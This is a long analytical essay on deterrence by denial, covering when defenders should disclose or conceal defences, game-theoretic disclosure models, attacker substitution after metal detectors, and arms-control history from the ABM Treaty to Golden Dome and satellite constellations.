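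An impressive sham would deter everyone only until somebody tested it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls a milder case that the strategist Edward Luttwak described during the Cold War. Soviet warships looked more frightening than the better American ships because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks, while the American ships kept their missiles inside the hull.

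Attackers eventually find out about both, but only by attacking, so a defender would much rather convince them beforehand. Suppose the attacker from the earlier example, who gives up once he puts his chance of success below 0.2, thinks there is one chance in ten that a perfect secret defence exists, and that otherwise half of his attacks would work. He will stop only after four failures in a row. Those four attacks do no harm if the defence is perfect, but if it fails 15 per cent of the time, there is nearly an even chance that at least one of them succeeds.

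### Why a large budget proves little

A standard way to make a claim believable is to do something one would be less willing to do if the claim were false. For example, a government that stations troops on an ally's border shows that it is serious about defending the ally. C.K. argues that such costly signals are likely to fail when the attacker doubts the defence's effectiveness rather than the defender's commitment. A government can spend as much on a bad system as on a good one, and may not know which it has bought, as BioWatch showed. New technologies make this problem worse because there are few past cases from which to learn what an effective defence looks like.

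Suppose an attacker thinks a new defence has a 50 per cent chance of working. Learning that it cost a billion dollars gives him no reason to change that estimate if a useless defence would have cost the same. A trial is more informative. If working defences pass nine trials in ten and useless ones pass one in ten, a pass should raise his estimate to 90 per cent.

A convincing trial of a defence may also teach an attacker how to get round it. During the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and Green and Long report that the Americans took years to recover some of the ability they lost. If a defender claims to have such a capability without proving it, the other side will probably not believe the claim.

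Some defences lose much more of their effectiveness than others when an enemy learns about them. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine protects people just as well after the government announces its size. But a list of the agents that a sensor can recognise would also show an enemy which ones it will miss. It therefore makes more sense to choose between openness and secrecy for each defence than for biodefence as a whole.

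### What deterrence adds to the cost of defence

The usual reply to doubts about signalling is that the defences are worth having anyway, so any deterrence requires almost nothing extra. C.K. thinks this overlooks several trade-offs, most importantly the loss of secrecy. Publicity may discourage most potential attackers and still leave the defender worse off, because those who remain know more about the defences.

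Suppose there are ten potential attackers. Seven could each do 1 unit of damage and three could each do 10. If the government keeps the defence secret, all ten attack and each has a 0.2 chance of success, so the expected damage is 7.4 units. If it publishes the details, the seven weaker attackers give up, but the other three find ways round the defence and raise their chance of success to 0.5. The expected damage roughly doubles to 15 units, but a government that counted only successful attacks would think publication had worked, because their expected number falls from 2 to 1.5.

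Governments can also keep too much secret. Plain defence has to cover accidents as well as attacks, and secrecy can make accidents more likely. C.K. gives the example of advanced AI that might cause harm without anyone directing it to. Outsiders need to inspect such systems, and a government that keeps them confidential for strategic reasons makes inspection harder.

C.K. also worries that a government may end up with new programmes or agencies whose main job is to send signals, because good defence is often invisible, while the measures that impress an adversary may protect hardly anyone. Green and Long point out that very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret capabilities, and those few are senior and busy. As a result, hardly anyone can compare what the country would gain by revealing a capability with what it would lose. They suggest a single oversight committee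 with its own full-time staff.

Deterring attackers costs more than only protecting against them. Besides knowing what attackers can do, the defender has to find out what they believe about the defences and keep checking as those beliefs change, which takes a lot of intelligence work. Certification, public tests and deployments meant to build a reputation also cost money. C.K. does not estimate these costs, which surely vary. Publishing the results of a hospital exercise that would have happened anyway costs almost nothing, but finding out what a foreign leader's advisers think of those results could be very expensive or impossible.

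### Models of disclosure

Game theorists have studied when a defender should reveal its preparations. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender that divides resources among several targets without knowing which the attacker values most. The attacker sees the allocation and picks the target with the highest expected payoff, which is the target's value to the attacker multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. In one version, the attacker also has an opportunity cost and attacks only if a target's expected payoff exceeds it.

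Bier finds that the defender should make the allocation public. The defender can publish whatever allocation would be best in secret, and may find a better one by taking the attacker's reaction into account. Showing that the most valuable targets are well protected can steer the attacker towards less damaging ones or persuade him not to attack at all.

The result depends on several conditions. Each extra dollar must buy some protection, though less than the dollar before it. Air marshals do not meet this condition because one marshal cannot be split between flights, so it is better to conceal which flights have one. The attacker must also know what the targets are worth. If he does not, he may infer it from what the defender protects, and decoys can mislead him. Finally, he must not prefer difficult targets for their own sake, as some computer hackers do.

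The model also leaves out the problem that worries C.K. most, because an attack's chance of success in it depends on how much the defender has spent, and learning about a defence doesn't help the attacker beat it. Bier's result is therefore a good reason to announce that a city has stocked antibiotics, but not to publish the technical details of its sensors.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled an attacker who chooses how much effort to make, and found that stronger defences can lead him either to increase his effort to compensate or to reduce it. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that setting defences first and in public can backfire if the government misjudges what the terrorist values. It may then spend too much on the most valuable targets or leave the less valuable ones undefended.

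*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who knows how vulnerable its sites are and an attacker who does not, but who can see how the defender allocates its resources. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but the attacker also learns from the spending that the site is weak, which makes him more likely to strike it.

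Powell finds that secrecy usually matters more than vulnerability, as long as an extra dollar improves weak sites no more than strong ones. The defender then spends the same amount on each site however vulnerable it is, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. If an extra dollar improves weak sites more, vulnerability can matter more than secrecy. A hospital whose old equipment would take years to replace should probably not draw attention to itself with a small, visible upgrade, but one that could fix its weakness in a weekend should do so even if attackers notice.

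Bier and Powell seem to give opposite advice because their models differ in what the defender has to hide. In Bier's model, the defender has no hidden weakness, so it loses nothing by being open about its defences. In Powell's, how the defender allocates its resources can reveal a weakness. Together, their results favour telling attackers about the overall level of protection while hiding how it varies from place to place.

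*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) analyses a defender that can tell the truth, say nothing or lie in each of several periods. The defender does best by telling the truth when the attacker already knows everything about it except its latest choice of defence, and telling the truth costs no more than the alternatives. Secrecy and deception can benefit the defender only when it has other private information, such as its costs.

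In one example, a defender can either pay for short-term measures such as police patrols, which leave an attack with a one in three chance of success, or invest in permanent protection, which at first leaves a one in two chance but partly carries over to the next period. Nine in ten defenders find patrols cheap, so they pay for them and truthfully say they have them. The tenth finds patrols expensive, perhaps because its voters dislike the spending, so it builds permanent protection but claims to have patrols. An attacker who hears the claim puts his chance of success at about 0.35, because such claims are usually true. That estimate deters him if an attack costs him 8 or 9 units. The claim makes no difference at a cost of 6, when he attacks anyway, or at 10, when he stays away regardless.

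A sham therefore works only while most similar claims are true, and only against attackers who are already close to giving up. Zhuang and colleagues found few cases in which secrecy or deception benefited the defender, far fewer than their frequency in real life would suggest. They think the difference may arise because real people are less rational than the players in the model. They also note that deception could later damage a defender's credibility, although they did not model this. Such damage would be severe for a health agency, which needs the public to believe it in an emergency.

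### When states reveal secret capabilities

These models describe what a rational defender ought to do. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examine what governments actually do, using American antisubmarine warfare during the Cold War as their case. They argue that in a long peacetime competition, a government may gain more from impressing its rivals with a capability that depends on secrecy than it loses in fighting strength by revealing it. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and if they doubt the adversary can develop countermeasures.

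Two cases from their 2017 article illustrate this. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans kept quiet. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it expensive and bureaucratically difficult to change their procedures.

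A government should be fairly open about vaccine factories that can switch from one disease to another, because an enemy who knows about them can't easily make them useless, and the country can build more. It should be much more careful about revealing a detection method that works only because nobody has tried to avoid it.

This evidence is a limited guide to deterrence by denial because it concerns two superpowers that watched each other closely for decades, and it explains more about when states reveal capabilities than about whether revealing them prevented an attack. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, lists compensating for battlefield weakness among the reasons states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis, so a rival who knows this may also take a sudden disclosure as a sign of trouble.

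### Which attackers would notice

A state with an intelligence service will probably notice a serious defensive programme even if the defender says little about it, because it can read budgets, watch exercises and recruit informants. It can also look for gaps, so the attacker most likely to learn that the defence works is also the best able to exploit its details. With such a state, a defender can use private channels, giving diplomats or intelligence officers enough evidence to show that the defence works without publishing it.

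Organised groups notice less, but they do pay attention to defences around their targets. Zhuang and Bier quote the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that terrorists "analyze defenses" and "plan accordingly". A group planning to attack an airport can see the guards and scanners. It is less clear that such a group would follow improvements in disease surveillance or understand how they affected its plans.

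Lone attackers are the hardest to reach, because some will never look at the defences and others may know them better than any foreign government does. C.K. mentions Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He would have learned nothing new from a public statement about American preparedness. DiEuliis and Giordano expect this category to grow as biotechnology gives small groups and skilled individuals capabilities that once required a state programme.

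Publicity can also draw attention to a method of attack, as al-Zawahiri's memo about biological weapons suggests. This risk depends on the audience too. A state's weapons scientists already know which methods exist, so a warning gives them few ideas. A message intended for unknown individuals has to go to everybody, including many people who had never thought about the weapon. It might easily interest more people in the weapon than it deters.

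Officials can reduce this risk by talking about the defence instead of the threat. A statement such as "Our hospitals can treat 10,000 extra patients within two days" gives a hostile planner reason to expect less from an attack, without giving a disturbed individual new ideas. A press conference on how easily someone could poison a city gives that individual ideas and does not deter the planner. Governments should still not expect much from any form of signalling against lone attackers, and will have to rely on the defences themselves and on access controls.

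### Ways to prove a defence without explaining it

Public exercises are the most familiar way to demonstrate a defence, and they also improve it. Holmes warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. An emergency plan that few staff have read may fail for the same reason. But a staged exercise proves little, since the organisers can choose a scenario they know they will pass. A surprise exercise is more convincing and more likely to reveal failures. The organisers can then publish how quickly hospitals responded without identifying which ones ran short of supplies.

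Independent testing better addresses the suspicion that officials overrate their own defences. Testers from outside the programme could try to defeat the system, give the full results to the people who can fix the problems, and publish only a summary. An adversary would learn, for example, that the system stopped 46 of 50 attempts, but not how the other four got through.

The government must not be free to publish only its successes. In the earlier example, useless defences pass one trial in ten. If the government can run five trials in private and announce a single pass, a useless defence will give it a pass to announce about 41 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows this should raise his estimate that the defence works from 50 per cent to only about 71, instead of 90. The government would restore most of the lost credibility by announcing the number of trials in advance and publishing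 the result, whatever it is.

Powell's work suggests that publishing a national or regional score is safer than publishing one for each hospital or power station, which would let an attacker choose the weakest. The adversary must also trust the testers, which is difficult if the defending government pays them. Foreign experts might be more believable, but they would also learn the weaknesses. Testers can also try only the methods they have thought of, and a capable state may find another. Independent testing is therefore a good way to show that a defence is not a sham, but it cannot prove that the defence will hold against a determined and inventive enemy.

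**Selective disclosure** means revealing what a capability can do while hiding how it does it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies several American cases, including stealth aircraft and the Homing Overlay Experiments, an early missile defence programme. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets know in the 1980s that its stealth technology worked, while apparently feeding them false information about the details. This may have strengthened deterrence without revealing how to counter the technology. The approach depended on unusually good intelligence about what the Soviets were looking for, which few defenders will have about a terrorist group.

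Secrecy is also less useful when attackers can test the defence. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) points out that people can probe firewalls and mass-market software easily and repeatedly, learning from each attempt. Hiding how these defences work delays them only briefly, while disclosing a flaw can help other users repair it. Attackers have few chances to experiment on a military base, so secrets about its defences last longer.

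Randomised defences avoid much of the risk of disclosure, because an attacker can know exactly how they work without knowing where they will be on a given day. American airports, air marshals and the coast guard have used randomised schedules. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) found in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* that a defender can sometimes do even better by releasing part of what it knows.

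Their example is a wildlife reserve with two lowland and two mountain pastures. Each day, two rhinos graze, either one in each lowland pasture or one in each mountain pasture. A ranger knows which, and can guard one pasture. A poacher gains 2 from an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches her attacking a guarded one, loses 0.5 if she finds no rhino, and gets 0 if she stays at home.

Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 55 per cent of days, and the ranger picks at random between the two pastures where they are. A poacher who goes to a lowland pasture gains 0.5 on average when the rhinos are in the lowlands and loses 0.5 when they are not. The trip is worth 0.05 on average, so she goes every day, and no other patrol schedule would keep her at home.

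Now suppose the ranger announces where the rhinos are on 10 per cent of all days, chosen at random from the days when they are in the lowlands. On the remaining days the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to gain nothing from a trip. If the ranger makes the announcement slightly more often, the poacher expects to lose by making a trip on a day without one. He then stays at home about nine days in ten, although the ranger has no extra guards and has told no lies.

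This works only if the poacher knows the ranger's rule and can check that the ranger follows it. The two sides' interests must also not be exactly opposed. Rabinovich and colleagues show that the defender should reveal nothing if everything the attacker gains is an equal loss to the defender. Randomisation itself is more widely useful. For example, inspectors could announce that they will audit one laboratory in ten each month without saying which.

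### Evidence that the message arrived

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that a signal worked, because most potential attackers do nothing in most years. The best evidence would show that the adversary itself judged an attack less likely to succeed because of the defence. It might come from an intercepted assessment, a captured memo or a defector's testimony. The next best evidence is intelligence about what the adversary knows. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of American stealth systems had helped the Soviets to anticipate future threats, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. This suggests that the Soviets knew about the capability without knowing how to defeat it, though it doesn't show that this knowledge made Moscow more cautious.

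Changes in behaviour are easier to observe but harder to interpret. Soviet missile submarines gradually withdrew to protected waters near home as Western tracking improved. Holmes thinks the tracking was one reason, but longer-range missiles had also made it possible to stay near home, and the Soviets had long preferred defence. The case that a disclosure changed an adversary's behaviour is stronger if the change comes soon afterwards, and if similar adversaries who did not hear of the disclosure carry on as before.

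Work on a countermeasure is good evidence that an adversary has noticed a defence and takes it seriously, but it also means that he has not given up. Lone attackers usually reveal nothing until after an arrest, when investigators can read their notes and search histories. People who gave up because of a defence are unlikely to be arrested, so investigators' records will mostly come from people it failed to deter.

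## When blocked attackers turn to other weapons or targets

An attacker who believes that a defence works still has his aims, his money and his people. He may give up or look for another way to do harm. The third premise of the case for denial is that he does not find one that is just as harmful. Economists who study terrorism usually call this switch to other weapons or targets "substitution" or "transference".

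C.K. argues that the risk is greatest with general-purpose technologies, because skills and equipment carry over easily from one use to another. Drone builders and programmers can often change their method within weeks, while a factory that makes one type of missile can make little else. Defences may then change the kind of arms race instead of slowing it, as rivals turn from vertical to horizontal proliferation and build more kinds of weapon.

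This isn't always worse for the defender. A rival that spreads its engineers over five projects may do none of them well, though the defender must then prepare for all five. C.K. accepts that the balance depends on the technology, and makes an exception for artificial intelligence. AI is becoming more general for reasons unrelated to anyone's defences, so denial probably adds little to that trend.

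### An attacker with three methods

Suppose an attacker can choose between methods A, B and C, which are worth 30, 22 and −5 to him. Holding back is worth 0. The table shows what he does when the defender blocks A, when it makes B more expensive, and when it does both.

| Defender's measures | A | B | C | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 22 | −5 | Uses A |
| A defence that blocks A | −10 | 22 | −5 | Uses B |
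| A measure that adds 25 to the cost of B | 30 | −3 | −5 | Uses A |
| Both | −10 | −3 | −5 | Holds back |

Suppose a defence completely blocks attack A, and the attacker switches to attack B. If A would have done 40 units of harm and B does 60, the defence has made matters worse. If B does only 15, the defence was worth having even though the attacker still attacks. A defence should therefore be judged by the harm the attacker ends up doing, because a count of attacks would show no change in either case.

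An attacker might prefer a less harmful method because harm isn't the main aim. A hostage-taker wants a ransom or publicity, and a government may want a weapon it can control. Blocking the method such attackers prefer can easily push them towards a more harmful one. A sect that wants as many deaths as possible has probably already picked the deadliest method it can manage, so its second choice is likely to be less deadly.

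Evaluators who studied the two measures separately would conclude that the defence against A does harm and that the restriction on B does nothing, yet together the measures stop the attacker. This success is fragile, because he will take up C if new technology makes it cheaper by more than 5.

### Hijackers and burglars

The best-documented case of displacement began in January 1973, when American airports installed metal detectors. Hijackings soon fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines what happened to other kinds of attack. It uses quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and vector autoregression, a statistical method that estimates how the number of attacks of each type depends on earlier numbers of every type. The model also includes a term for each of six policies that switches on when the policy begins, to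 pick out changes that the earlier pattern does not explain.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies similarly led, in the long run, to fewer sieges in which attackers took hostages inside a building but more assassinations, since diplomats still had to leave the embassy.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates the evidence for crime policies, summarises a review that pooled this study with four others. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period (a quarter of a year in most of the studies). The reviewers found no significant effect on all attacks combined. Enders went further in an interview for Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama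 article, and described the substitution as one for one.

This account is probably too simple. Most of the five studies share authors and draw on the same chronology of attacks, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as five independent studies would. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, which makes it hard to say how much of the fall in hijackings was due to metal detectors. Some hijackers only wanted to get to Cuba, so they had little reason to switch to kidnapping diplomats, which would not have taken them there.

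Political groups, though, had close substitutes for hijacking. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, point out that hijackings and other hostage-taking can both bring ransoms, prisoner releases and a great deal of media attention. They also report that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. This matches the example where B does more harm than A.

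The detectors cut hijackings sharply in 1973, but some hijackers found ways round them. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when some attackers carried plastic guns and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable. The defence therefore needed updating within about five years.

The evidence on ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of projects that remove opportunities for crime, such as by improving locks or lighting. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check on whether crime had moved elsewhere, and these contained 574 separate checks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each was consistent with displacement.

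Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent they found a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted. One likely reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the new measures stop. These percentages are shares of checks, not of crimes. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the effects. When crime moved to other areas in those studies, it tended to rise there by less than the project had reduced it. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about policing, judging displacement "far from inevitable" and a spread of benefits more likely.

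The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile when we consider how much an attacker wants his goal and how many other ways he has to reach it. Many burglars respond to an open window and may not bother to walk to the next street if it is shut. A terrorist organisation has a cause, a budget and members whose job is to plan attacks, and a state has more money, scientists and time than either. The terrorism studies are therefore the better guide to most misuse of advanced technology, while the crime studies are more relevant to opportunists who would copy an easy method but not invent one.

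### Multiple warheads, decoys and the 1972 treaty

Missile defence has the longest record of states responding to each other's defences. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow. The United States was working on its own interceptors, but it also developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to release several warheads aimed at different targets. It deployed the first missiles carrying them in 1970.

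Adding warheads to a missile gives the attacker an advantage, because the defender may need more than one interceptor for each. A defender that fires two interceptors at each warhead needs two for a missile with one warhead and 20 for a missile with ten. Decoys are even cheaper than extra warheads. In space, a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so a defender that cannot tell them apart has to shoot at both.

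C.K. cites these weapons as the historical precedent for horizontal proliferation. The claim is stronger for decoys than for multiple warheads, because a decoy is useless unless somebody is trying to shoot the warhead down. A British missile submarine carried 16 missiles with three warheads each, or 48 in all, while Moscow had 64 interceptors. Britain spent about £1 billion on an upgrade called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and other aids. It would have had no reason to do this if Moscow had been undefended.

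Interceptors such as those around Moscow encouraged the early development of multiple warheads, but American planners also wanted them to cover more Soviet targets without paying for more missiles. Such motives seem to have been enough to sustain the technology once it existed. In 1972 the two countries agreed to keep their defences very small, yet the United States went on adding warheads to its missiles, and the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs a few years later.

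The 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota and shut it down within months after it became operational.

The two governments agreed to limit their own missile defences because each expected the other to answer a large defence with more weapons, and both would then have spent heavily without becoming safer. The treaty's cap also made each side's defence predictable to the other. A planner who knows that an enemy can have no more than 100 interceptors can work out how many warheads are enough to get past them. Without a cap, the planner has to prepare for the largest defence the enemy might build in the next 15 years, and will probably ask for too many warheads. On the day they signed the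 treaty, the two sides also signed an interim agreement that froze the number of their missile launchers.

By 2000 the United States wanted a national defence against small missile attacks from countries such as North Korea. The American Institute of Physics's *CBO Paper Questions Missile Defense Cost, Schedule* (2000) described Russia as reluctant to revise the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to permit one. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles.

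The two countries continued to reduce their deployed warheads, first under a short treaty signed in 2002 and then under New START, signed in 2010. But Russia also developed new kinds of weapons. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a glider that manoeuvres at hypersonic speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. The cruise missile and the torpedo do not travel through space, so interceptors built to hit warheads there cannot stop them.

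Fewer weapons of more kinds is what C.K.'s argument predicts. But the treaties, like the interceptors, gave Russian designers a reason to look for something new, because they limited how many missiles Russia could deploy and New START did not cover the torpedo or the cruise missile. The American defence was also tiny, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against more than a thousand Russian warheads, so any Russian response to it was a response to what the Americans might build later. Prestige and the interests of weapons designers surely mattered too. A few dozen interceptors were a much more serious problem for China, which had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland at the time of the withdrawal.

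### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the large defence that Russian planners had feared, a shield for the whole United States now called Golden Dome. He put the price at $175 billion that May, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since promised to stay within $185 billion (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

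The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system with the abilities Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 per cent of this would pay for interceptors in space. These are attractive because they could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases warheads or decoys, which would counter the attacker's earlier adaptations.

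Stopping missiles from low orbit is expensive because satellites there keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten intercontinental missiles launched almost simultaneously. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains, the thin air at that height gradually drags them down. One full set would cost about $172 billion, and the four sets needed over 20 years would cost about $686 billion, most of the $743 billion CBO estimates for the satellite layer.

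These figures imply that the defender needs 780 satellites for each missile in the attack, at about $17 billion every five years. If the requirement grows in proportion, an adversary that adds one missile to a simultaneous launch forces the defender either to spend another $17 billion or to let a missile through. An intercontinental missile costs far less than that, so in the earlier model, the adversary can restore p far more cheaply than the United States can lower it.

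CBO's estimate may be too high. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that CBO had to make assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. Guetlein says outsiders have misjudged a largely secret design, and he hopes lasers and AI will reduce the cost of each interception. Novelly reports that his office first briefed CBO only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026. But a cheaper system may be a smaller one. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military policy, concludes from the gap between the estimates that the government is not building what the order described. Senator Angus King told the hearing that nationwide coverage seemed "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. The answer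 also matters for displacement, because an attacker can aim at whoever is left out.

Even the system CBO costed would deter only some attacks. It could fully engage a strike by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, CBO thinks the shield might deter small raids and encourage large ones. A government considering firing three missiles as a warning might conclude that it has to fire 200 or none. Most governments would choose none, which is a real benefit, but the danger is that a few would fire 200.

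Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. That October, Russia announced successful tests of its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. Putin had presented both weapons seven years earlier, so the tests should not be attributed to Golden Dome. China's nuclear build-up also began before the project. The Pentagon estimated that China already had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Supporters of missile defence use this history to argue that rivals expand whether or not the United States defends itself. They are right that restraint would not have stopped the build-up, but no one yet has evidence about how much further Russia and China will go if thousands of interceptors appear in orbit.

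The simplest response, deploying more warheads, has had no treaty limits since New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report's assessment that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

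In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty lapsed without an American response to the offer. Trump called for a new agreement instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would observe the numerical limits as long as the United States did, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Such a promise may hold for a while, since extra warheads cost money, but neither side now has inspectors to check the other's compliance, and either can change its mind without notice.

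### Satellites

Constellations, which are large groups of small satellites, provide a different sort of denial. A country that relies on five big communications satellites loses a fifth of its capacity if an enemy shoots one down. If it spreads the same capacity over 5,000 small ones, it loses only 0.02 per cent with each hit, and the enemy needs 500 successful shots to remove a tenth. Each satellite is no harder to hit, so p stays the same, but the constellation removes nearly all of B, the value of hitting it.

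Ukraine's armed forces have depended on Starlink, SpaceX's constellation of several thousand satellites, since 2022. Russia has not shot any of them down, although it showed that it could by destroying one of its own old satellites in a test in November 2021. Instead, it has tried to jam the signals. This form of displacement is fairly benign because jamming stops when the transmitter is switched off, while a destructive strike leaves debris that endangers everyone's satellites. Many states have pledged not to carry out destructive tests for this reason.

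An enemy that gains nothing by attacking a constellation may consider attacking a more worrying target, the few satellites in high orbits that warn of a nuclear attack. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) warns that the victim could interpret such an attack as the start of a nuclear war. She supports an agreement between the United States, Russia and China to keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's high-altitude satellites. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have suggested 700 kilometres.

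In February 2024, American officials disclosed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would carry a nuclear device. Russia denies having such a plan. An explosion in low orbit would destroy nearby satellites at once and damage many more over the following weeks as they passed through the lingering radiation. Having thousands of satellites is little protection, because the weapon does not have to hit them one by one.

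This weapon may be a response to satellite constellations. Its special advantage is that it works against large numbers of satellites, and Russia already has cheaper ways to destroy a single one. Western intelligence services reportedly also suspect Russia of working on a weapon that would scatter clouds of pellets in Starlink's orbits, which would make sense for the same reason.

It is less clear from the timing whether Russia began the nuclear project in response to satellite constellations. American officials have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched on 5 February 2022, almost three weeks before it invaded Ukraine. They also say they had known of Russian interest in such a weapon for years. The project therefore cannot have begun as a reaction to Starlink's part in the war. It could still be a reaction to constellations in general, since SpaceX began launching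 Starlink in bulk in 2019, the year the Pentagon set up an agency to build its own constellation.

Russia has other possible motives. It depends less on satellites than the United States does, so it would lose less if every country's satellites stopped working, and it has feared American interceptors in space since the 1980s. Constellations may well have made the nuclear weapon more attractive to Russia, but the public evidence does not show that they caused it. If the United States puts 7,800 interceptors in low orbit, Russia will have a much stronger reason to want such a weapon.

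The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but nobody inspects satellites before launch. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban. Radiation shielding and spare capacity in higher orbits or on the ground would help. Pressure from China might help too, since a Russian nuclear explosion in orbit would also wreck the large satellite constellations China is building.

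### What a narrow defence needs beside it

In the three-method example, adding 25 to the cost of B made the defence worthwhile. For nuclear weapons, this would mean limiting the attacker's next-best option, with the limits agreed before or together with the defence. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) describes a growing consensus in Washington that any new treaty must cover Russia's new types of weapon and China's arsenal. Péczeli suggests a legally binding cap on hypersonic gliders. New START already applied to gliders launched on intercontinental missiles, but not to weapons that spend less than half their flight on a ballistic path. A cap would leave other gaps, so negotiators need to consider what a blocked designer would build next under each proposal.

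**Broad defences** reduce the value of several methods at once. Suppose a broad measure lowers the value of each of the three methods by 23. A is then worth 7, B is worth −1 and C is worth −28. The attacker still uses A, so the measure has neither deterred him nor moved him to another method. But a narrow defence now has to lower A's value by only a little more than 7 to stop him altogether. Without the broad measure, it would have had to lower A's value by 30, and he would have switched to B. This is a good reason to pay for general hospital capacity and adaptable vaccine production before building defences against particular diseases.

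Enders told Bocchino that freezing terrorists' assets and reducing their numbers works better than guarding particular targets, because a group with less money has less to spend on every kind of attack. But force can bring in new recruits. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on American and British interests jumped in the three months after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, and took about a year to return to their earlier level. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term benefit from that raid and the tougher laws that accompanied it. Cutting off money and weapons seems the safer part of Enders's advice.

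No defence stays broad enough forever, so the defender also needs **monitoring for new methods**. The plastic guns of the late 1970s were a predictable response to metal detectors, and airport authorities could have paid a few people in 1973 to think about such responses. Whoever does the monitoring should also track prices, because a small fall in cost may be enough to make an unused method, like C, attractive. Their reports should cover related threats as well as the original one. Otherwise, if attackers move from hijacking to kidnapping, one agency will see a success and another will see an unrelated problem.

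Agreed limits on the defence itself make sense only in the unusual case where the adversary can respond more cheaply than the defender can defend, and both sides can count what they are limiting. Missile interceptors meet the first condition and largely meet the second. Vaccines meet neither, so nobody should agree to limit them.

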